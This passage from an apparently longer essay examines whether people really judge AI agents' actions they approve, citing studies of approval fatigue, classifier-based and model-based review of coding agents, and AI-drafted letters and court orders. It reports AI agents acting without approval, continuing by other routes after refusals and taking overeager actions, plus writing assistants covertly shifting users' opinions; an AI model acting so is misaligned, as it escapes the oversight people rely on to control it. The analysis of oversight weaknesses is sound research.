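Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work, and sorted the systems into three roles. In healthcare, the AI was an assistant that suggested or flagged things, and clinicians judged and overrode its output as a normal part of their job. In finance, it was an arbiter that approved or denied loans and left bank staff to explain the result to customers. In management, it was a manager that assigned work or made recommendations the organisation expected people to follow.

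Lee and colleagues classed a system that made recommendations as a manager, rather than an assistant, when people were expected to follow its recommendations and had to justify departing from them. A recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." The director could formally reject any recommendation, but the team usually went along unless someone had a very strong reason to object.

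The same benefits software could therefore be an assistant in one office and a manager in another, even if the screens and the officers' right to say no were identical. An officer who has to justify only the awards she changes is in the recruiting director's position. Suppose she can amend the £40 proposal to £100, but she minds justifying the change as much as she minds an error of £60 a week. She then has no reason to make the change, so £40 goes through, and the assistant regains much of the power it lost when she was allowed to amend its proposals.

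The loan staff were worse off because they often had no useful power to refuse. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had little means of adding them and still had to face the customer. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. A benefits officer would be in this position if the payment software had no field for exceptional hardship and the refusal still went out under her name.

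Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are. The examples of each role also came almost entirely from one industry, so some of the differences between assistants and arbiters may really be differences between medicine and banking. People also sometimes manage to refuse a system's decisions even when refusing is hard. A worker at a chain that used software to schedule shifts said that staff followed it for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred.

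There are also good reasons to make people explain why they depart from a system's proposals. A supply chain analyst in the study complained that workers who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. In the benefits office, an officer who can overturn proposals without giving a reason may overturn good ones, or favour claimants she likes. The problem is asking for reasons only when she disagrees. The office could instead ask her for a short reason in a random sample of decisions, including those where she accepted the proposal, so that she would sometimes have to explain why £40 was enough. Disagreeing would then require no more explanation than agreeing.

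## Whether approving an action amounts to judging it

Suppose the benefits officer approves forty decision letters in a morning, and one claimant later asks whether a person judged her case. The office can show her a log entry with the officer's name and the time. It would argue that the officer saw the letter, was free to refuse it and approved it, so the officer must have judged the case.

The best evidence on this argument comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. They often ask permission before running a command or changing a file, and their makers record the answers. A dangerous command is also easier to define than a wrongly refused hardship claim, so researchers can include one among the requests and count how many people stop it.

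### Seeing the request

Software sometimes approves an action before the user sees the request. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval", the setting between always allowing an action and blocking it. Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model had reviewed the action instead of the user, and they found no way to turn this off other than removing the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who trusted the setting would have believed she was approving actions she never saw.

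A prompt that reaches a person may not show what she is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, found that most prompts in the products it covered show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). A prompt to run a setup script, for example, names the script but doesn't list the files it will change. People publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports don't measure how often that happens, but they illustrate how someone can see a request without seeing the action. Similarly, the officer who approves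 a heating award sees the award but doesn't know that approving it closes a rent application.

Many developers also don't read the prompts closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

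Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to take much more care when approving the agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents. In the benefits office, an officer who corrects every sentence of a draft letter could similarly approve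 the assistant's request to close the claim without reviewing it closely.

### Being free to refuse

Developers can click no whenever they like, and doing so usually causes only a short delay, so this premise holds better in coding than in workplaces where people have to justify their refusals. But it isn't always clear what a refusal achieves. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach still complied with the refusals.

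Agents are designed to look for alternatives when a user refuses an action, and often the user wants this. But "no" can mean "not with this command" or "don't do this at all", and the prompt has one button for both. If the officer refuses to let the assistant phone a claimant's employer, she probably doesn't want it to email the employer either. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

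### One dangerous command each

A person can see a request, be free to refuse it, and still approve it without judging it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains the most direct test of this. In auto mode, users no longer get a prompt for each action. Instead, a model called a classifier sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

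People can think about a command and still get it wrong, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that nobody judged. Stronger evidence is that testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The commands presumably didn't become harder to recognise, so testers were probably losing attention after answering many similar requests, which is called approval fatigue. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, which could explain part of the fall. But fatigue can't easily explain why testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

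Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is little evidence of how well they review, because most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The more dangerous commands reviewers catch, the more their approval raises the odds that a command is safe. Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous, so the odds that a command is safe are 99 to 1. If people approve every safe command and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, their approval raises the odds to 99 ÷ 0.864, or about 115 to 1. After they have seen 50 prompts, their approval raises the odds to only about 104 to 1. If the classifier also allows every safe command, its approval raises the odds to about 900 to 1.

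The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers at work. The testers were in a test environment, with no code or data of their own to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish a careful tester who slipped once from one who never read a prompt. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people click through prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier.

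Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and because people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

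The classifier's 89% also depends on the test. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside tests in which that earlier version missed up to 81%. Those tests used deliberately ambiguous requests, so 81% is unlikely to be typical, but a planted command that is "clearly dangerous" is probably close to the easiest case to catch.

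### What the people added to the classifier

In Anthropic's data, having both a person and the classifier check every command, with either able to stop it, would have stopped 6 more commands than the classifier alone and 800 more than people alone. The classifier blocked 937 commands in total and people stopped 143, so both stopped 137 of the same commands. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
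|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these reviewers to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%, but people would have had to answer every prompt.

If the reviewers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, their 13.6% catch rate means they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they stopped only six. They seem to have done worst on the commands where a second check would have been most useful, perhaps because whatever made the classifier miss those commands also made them look harmless to the reviewers.

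The calculation applies to reviewers like these, not to all reviewers. A reviewer who stopped 60% of what the classifier missed would have raised the total substantially, to about 1,007.

In easier conditions, people do stop unwanted actions at about that rate. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

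Wording alone can't explain the gap, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to answer and no other work to do. The unwanted actions were also milder. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, and some may have thought about it and decided it was a good idea. Approving overreach like this can reflect a judgement, which is rarely true of approving a clearly dangerous command.

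### Three interruptions instead of 720

OpenAI has also replaced most prompts with a model's review, and few requests then reach a person, according to its figures. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. It needs permission to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent answers these requests in place of the user.

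In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. OpenAI estimates that interruptions fell by a factor of roughly 200 across its internal use.

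Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, a slightly higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Yet in OpenAI's synthetic tests it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. A reviewer's approval rate therefore reveals very little about whether it is judging. A manager would have little reason to worry that an officer approves 97% of letters, or to feel reassured that another approves 80%.

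Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. In their testing, it approved some commands it should not have. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it does not check what happens inside, and they do not present it as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. The 90.3% figure comes from invented cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones to measure.

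### How approving wears people down

The makers of these tools mostly treat fatigue as a reason to ask people for approval less often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should also redesign agents around the people who supervise them. Building on Bainbridge's case, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to supervise it while pursuing her own task. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them, then asks her to approve steps that are nearly always fine. Her attention drops and, over months, her skill fades.

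AI assistants add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's process plants did not have, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user is likely to approve a plan if the explanation reads well. If developers count her approval as success, training can unintentionally favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a hypothesis, but a milder version of the problem appears in how companies measure their reviewers. OpenAI tested how often Auto-review accepted requests that users had already approved. This is a sensible measure of how much the tool gets in the way, but if those users clicked yes to almost everything, agreeing with them doesn't show that the tool is safe. Salerno and colleagues make a similar point about software that learns a user's permissions from her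 past answers. Someone who has approved the same request thirty times may want it approved automatically, or may have been in a hurry.

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings. Strategic friction makes reviewers think, for instance by having them record their own view before they see the agent's. Decision design limits approval to actions that need it and groups related actions together. Behavioural monitoring checks for signs of weakening review, such as less time per request with no change in the approval rate, and includes planting known errors. Training includes regular practice without AI, and workload measures include breaks and rotation. Under role design, reviewers should not gain from approving or have to meet a volume target.

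Some of these remedies have drawbacks for the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to rate staff. An officer who knows the office times her reviews may also leave each letter open for a minute before clicking yes.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks users to authorise actions in the middle of a task. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. Wu and colleagues, however, found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy added safeguards to compensate. These developers also tended to approve more requests without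 close review.

Better explanations and records would help, but they wouldn't solve the problem, because someone has to read them. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired or have too much to read.

Their case seems weakest where it treats fatigue and loss of skill as one process. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within a session, so it can't be a loss of skill, and a break might reverse it. Restoring skill that has faded over two years takes practice. The distinction matters to the benefits office because shorter queues could cure its officers' fatigue and still leave nobody who can spot an odd payslip.

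### Asking for fewer, larger decisions

If people stop reading after fifty requests, the obvious response is to make fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second safeguard's routine requests use up the attention the person needs to catch the one dangerous action, so it is less safe than it looks. The paper's results come from modelling, not tests on people.

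Asking someone to approve a plan is one way to reduce the number of requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, so people engage more with plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, concerns what the user cares about, and arrives before the agent has done the work.

But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users caught dangerous plans, because a user can also reject a plan when she prefers a different design or has changed her mind. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in the plans, so its study can't show how many people would have noticed one. Approving a plan also isn't the same as approving every action that follows, since an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers assumed that it would.

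In the benefits office, the officer could approve a plan before the assistant starts on a complicated claim. The plan might set out which documents the assistant will request, how it will treat irregular income and what would count as enough evidence. She is much more likely to notice a bad approach in the plan than in the fortieth finished letter. She would still need to judge the letter, because the plan can't include facts that nobody has found yet.

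Standing rules are another way to reduce requests, but the results are discouraging. Yan had one group decide in advance whether the assistant should be allowed to spend, send, delete and read private information, be forbidden to, or have to ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

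They may have approved more because setting the rules made them trust the prompts that still reached them. But those rules also determined which prompts they saw, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason. It does suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people careful.

### Showing what an action will do

Another response is to change what the prompt shows. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful, but a diff does give a reviewer something definite to check, whereas with a command she has to imagine the consequences.

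Zhong and colleagues took this further with a file system called YoloFS. The agent works without asking permission for each command, but the system holds back its changes until the end of the session. The user sees which files the agent added, changed, moved or deleted, and accepts or discards the result. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents corrected the problem themselves in 8, and in the other 3 the system held the changes for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

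This lets the user review what a command did instead of predicting what it will do. It works only for actions that software can hold back. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still requires the user's approval before an agent accesses sensitive files. The experiments tested the system and the agents, but not how well real users review the final list.

Much of this would suit a benefits office, where letters and payments can usually wait for an officer's approval. Ordinary software could turn the assistant's pending tool calls into a short list: pay £100 a week for heating, close the rent application, send this letter. The officer would then have some chance of noticing that the rent application was about to be closed. Salerno and colleagues also suggest showing whether an action can be undone. Before an application is closed, for example, the prompt could show whether the claimant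 would have to apply again.

### Keeping people for high stakes

Companies increasingly let a model handle routine requests and leave the serious ones to people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It was blunter in the earlier post, where it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

People may not be careful even when a request is serious. Wu and colleagues found that developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. In Yan's study, a model screened the actions for one group of users. It allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task, so most of the prompts these users saw were about unwanted actions. They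 still approved 46% of them, and blocked slightly fewer than the people who were asked about all 18 actions.

Anthropic's classifier refuses a risky action itself and leaves the agent to find another way, returning to manual approval only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This avoids the weak step in Yan's design, where a person can reverse a correct warning with a click, but the software will sometimes refuse something the user wanted. The user should probably make the final decision about a $12 insurance policy, but a refusal that takes some effort to overturn seems better when the action would delete a company's records.

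High-stakes review may work best when it doesn't look like another prompt. If the officer has clicked yes all morning, a suspected fraud should not appear in the same window with the same button. She could open it as a separate task, with the documents and time to read them. Reviewing the case would then be her job rather than an interruption to it, just as editing AMIE's notes was the physicians' job. Reviewers like that would probably catch more errors than Anthropic's testers did, though nobody has run the same test on them.

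### Whether screening preserves approval or replaces it

Auto-review approved 713 requests in OpenAI's sample without any person approving them. It replaced the human approver in those cases, and Anthropic accurately describes its own classifier as "a substitute for a human approver."

Users arguably still approve actions in part when they switch the mode on and set the task, since the classifier checks each action against what they asked for. Organisations often work this way, as when a manager sets a spending limit and doesn't sign each receipt. But this depends on the user having chosen the mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, so many users will never have chosen it. The classifier can also get the user's wishes wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the earlier version, it had identified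 the danger but concluded that the user had consented.

For coding, replacing human approval is probably still worthwhile. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, so the realistic alternative was often no review. Where people did review, they exercised so little judgement in approving actions that dropping their approvals would have lost only 6 catches in 1,053.

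The benefits office can't make the same trade under its present rules, because only a person may grant or refuse a claim. A model's approval wouldn't decide it. The office can, however, use software to compare each letter with the documents and send faulty ones back for more preparation. The officer would still have to approve every letter that passed, which keeps her approval fully in place, at least formally.

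It also makes her approval harder to do well. Suppose the screen were as good with letters as Anthropic's classifier was with planted commands. If 5 letters in 100 are wrong, it would stop about 4.5 of them and leave roughly one wrong letter in every 170, so she would spend her days confirming good letters. If she wrongly overturned more than about 0.6% of the good letters, she would add more errors than she removed, even if she caught every remaining error. In the earlier illustration she wrongly overturned about 2%.

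So the better the screen, the more the officer's approval has to rest on accountability, and she provides very little of that by approving a letter she hasn't read. The claimant needs somebody who knows why the office refused her. If the officer doesn't have time to judge every letter, the office could reserve fewer decisions for her, as far as the law allows, while still including refusals and suspected fraud. That would be more honest than reserving every decision for her and counting her clicks as judgements.

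## Authorship: whose words and reasons they are

A claimant who phones about a refusal wants to speak to whoever wrote the letter, and in the benefits office it isn't obvious who that is. The assistant chose the words, but the officer's name is at the bottom and the office's rules treat the reasons as hers. She is the author if she meets three conditions:

1. She formed the reasons. She knows which facts led to the refusal and why, and could explain this without the letter in front of her.
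2. She controlled the content. She knew what was in the letter and could have changed any of it.
3. She is answerable. The claimant or her manager can require her to explain the letter, and she has to put it right if it is wrong.

The office can write a rule that makes her answerable and gives her the power to change the letter, but the rule can't make her read the letter or think about the claim.

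### Four cases

Someone who signs a letter without reading it is answerable for it but is not its author. Although she could have changed the letter, she didn't know what it said.

Suppose instead that she tells the assistant to refuse the claim because the claimant has £4,000 available to withdraw today, far more than the heating bill, and the assistant turns this into a letter. The reasons are hers, and she also controls the content if she reads the letter closely enough to notice where it departs from what she meant.

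Such departures are common. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to give their views on political questions by rating their agreement, listing their reasons as bullet points and writing a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the person's paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and were more confident (by 7.8 points).

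Giving the model reasons as well as a verdict hardly reduced the distortion. Across 20 scales, the average was 10.5 points with only the rating, 10.2 with the bullet points, and about 5 or 6 with the whole paragraph. An officer who was unsure about the £4,000 could therefore end up sounding certain, and a claimant may be less likely to appeal against a letter that sounds certain. But about half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may have been right, since people don't always manage to write what they think.

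AI can also distort writing in the other direction, by making it more neutral. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of AI led to a 68.9% increase in the share of essays that took no side on whether money buys happiness.

An AI draft that the officer edits lightly is harder to classify, because her edits could be the same whether the reasons were hers or the assistant's. Suppose the assistant writes the whole letter, and she corrects a date and changes "failed to provide" to "did not send". If she had already read the bank statements and decided to refuse, the draft mostly saved her some typing. If she read only the draft, the reasons came from the assistant and she accepted them.

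A minister who gives a speech by a human ghostwriter is answerable for it, and she controls it if she has read it and could change it. Whether she formed the reasons depends on how the speech was written. If she explained her policy to the ghostwriter at length, the process is much like dictation. If he devised the argument and she liked it, the reasons were his, at least to begin with. Few people object, partly because audiences know that ministers have speechwriters, and partly because somebody thought the argument through and can brief her before a difficult interview. The benefits assistant can also explain its draft on request, but the explanation may be new text with little connection to how it produced the draft.

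People seem to treat AI ghostwriters differently from human ones. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an "AI-Ghostwriter effect", in which people claimed authorship of AI-assisted text that they didn't feel they owned. According to *AnchoredAI* (2025), people were also more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI.

| Case | Formed the reasons | Controlled the content | Answerable |
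|---|---|---|---|
| Letter signed unread | No | No, despite having the power | Yes |
| Position dictated by the officer, phrased by the assistant | Yes | If she checks the wording against what she meant | Yes |
| AI draft, lightly edited | Only if she worked through the claim | Only as far as she read and understood it | Yes |
| Speech by a human ghostwriter | Only if the speaker worked through the argument | If the speaker read it and could change it | Yes |

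### Correct, approved and unexplained

Approving a letter doesn't make the officer its author, because she can approve it without knowing the reasons behind it, even when the letter is right.

Suppose the office refuses anyone with savings above £6,000, and the assistant drafts a refusal for a claimant who has £6,200. The officer compares the two numbers and approves the refusal. The claimant phones to say that £1,000 belongs to her sister, and asks why it counts. It counts under the office's rules because the account is in the claimant's sole name, and the assistant applied the rule correctly. But the officer never knew that the question had arisen, so she can only repeat the total.

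The claimant is worse off for this even though the refusal was correct. She doesn't learn which fact decided her claim, so she can't judge whether to appeal or what evidence to send. The office is also worse off, because an officer who never understood the first refusal has no reason to question the next one, even if that claimant has a joint account and a different rule applies.

Authorship doesn't imply approval either. A trainee can work out and write every line of a letter that only her manager may approve.

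### Drafted replies to patients

The best evidence on how much control people exercise over AI drafts comes from medicine, where many health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues tested the practice in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and that four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

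PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or at most 9, sent each draft unedited, so at least 4 must have edited it and left the error in. An edited letter is therefore weak evidence that somebody controlled its content. An officer who has just improved the tone of a refusal may feel that she has dealt with the letter.

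Four in five of the physicians said the drafts reduced their mental workload. With the faulty drafts, they probably saved some of that effort by checking less than they needed to. But doctors can also remember outdated vaccination advice, and nobody in the simulation wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made without the drafts.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed software logs from 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI's draft replies. With the drafts, staff turned messages around 6.76% faster, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but needed slightly more steps to handle them. The system drafted replies to every message, including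 the 80% that never received a reply. Any time saved comes from the drafts staff use, but they also spend time looking at drafts they discard.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in other clinics. In one pilot with 162 clinicians, the drafts didn't change how long people spent reading or replying, but the clinicians reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. In another, clinicians spent longer reading and sent longer replies. Starting from a draft may therefore feel easier without being faster, which still helps people who answer messages all evening. In a third, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That is far below the rate in Biro's simulation, perhaps because clinicians with real patients could ignore drafts they disliked.

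### How much editing a draft saves

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing burden by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. They counted how much of each draft matched the clinician's reply, how much the clinician would have to delete and how much she would have to add. With *m* matching parts, *d* deletions and *a* additions, the score is

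2*m* / (2*m* + *d* + *a*)

They interpret a score of 0.25 as a 25% reduction in editing, and the best models reached 0.25 or 0.26. The reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. Suppose a doctor would have written 7 sentences, and the AI's draft has 15, of which 3 match hers. (These proportions are close to the results for the best commercial model.) She deletes 12 sentences and writes 4, which makes 16 edits. Replacing the whole draft would take 22, so the score is 6/22, or about 0.27. Without the AI, she would only have written 7 sentences, so the draft saves her time only if reading it and deleting 12 sentences takes less time than writing 3.

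An AI draft may save doctors time even if they have to cut some of it, because deleting is quick. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, researcher Tim Burdick guesses that doctors would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. He also says colleagues report that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The researchers haven't yet measured how long doctors spend editing.

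When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians therefore disagree with one another about as much as with the best models, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a draft is bad. The kind of disagreement matters more for authorship. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. Three smaller models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2% of replies and offered an assessment in 89%.

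Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who felt constantly nauseous while taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change in her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor could correct the AI's sentence about diet and still not think to ask about pregnancy. The benefits officer faces the same risk when given a tidy draft refusing a claim for incomplete evidence, when the right response is to phone the claimant and ask what happened to the missing payslip.

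### When the draft changes the writer's mind

An officer who reads a draft carefully, agrees with it and can defend it would appear to meet all three conditions. That is less reassuring if she agrees because writing with the assistant changed her mind.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large test of this. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had been instructed to argue either for or against. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount. These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Only 10% of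 people whose assistant supported their view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant opposed their view.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't measure people's opinions before the task, which was a weakness. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did so in one of two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they started writing had less effect. The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons,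 genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

Two results suggest that careful users may still be influenced. In the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference, and neither did telling them afterwards.

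*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how this happens, based on 19 interviews and logs from 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever people paused to think, so they began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. Many accepted anything they didn't disagree with. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but wrote about harassment and fake news, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". People still felt in full control because they could edit the text.

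The logs fit this account. People who saw a suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it themselves, not counting any suggested text they accepted. Some of this association could run the other way, because the assistant was continuing what people had already begun to write. But the researchers randomly assigned the favourable and critical assistants, and the two groups wrote about noticeably different topics. The assistant supplied 31% of the text but cut writing time by only about 7.5%.

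Much of this evidence comes from one network of researchers, several of whom worked on all three studies. Other findings are mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which stories people wrote with an AI still contained stereotypes even when the AI suggested words that went against them, so writers don't adopt everything a model suggests. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured only short-term effects.

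The studies concern opinions on public questions, whereas a hardship claim comes with documents that can contradict the draft. The effect may also be weaker if it comes from putting an argument into one's own words, because an officer editing a finished letter writes less than someone composing an essay. The greater risk is probably that a slight bias in the assistant's drafts, such as treating irregular income as suspicious, influences an officer who finishes several a day. She might come to share the bias, and her sincere agreement would then be poor evidence that the drafts were right.

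### Two court orders

In October 2025, answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, admitted that their staff had used generative AI to draft court orders containing serious errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

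Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges said the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley says the judges had "approved" the orders. Both accounts can be true if approval required less than a full review. The judges were answerable for the orders throughout, but they evidently didn't control the content.

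Judges have always relied on clerks for drafts, and a clerk who drafts an order without AI has read the cases and can tell the judge why the argument works. Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders* reports that a law clerk in Judge Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that an intern in Judge Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT without permission. If neither of them worked through the law, the orders gave reasons that nobody had worked out.

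The judges' remedies address different parts of this problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*, Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft opinion and printed verification of each case it cites. That should catch invented quotations and so improve control over the content. Neals has added several levels of review and banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI, which returns the reasoning to the clerk. A judge could follow either set of rules and still sign an opinion they can't explain.

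### What medical journals require

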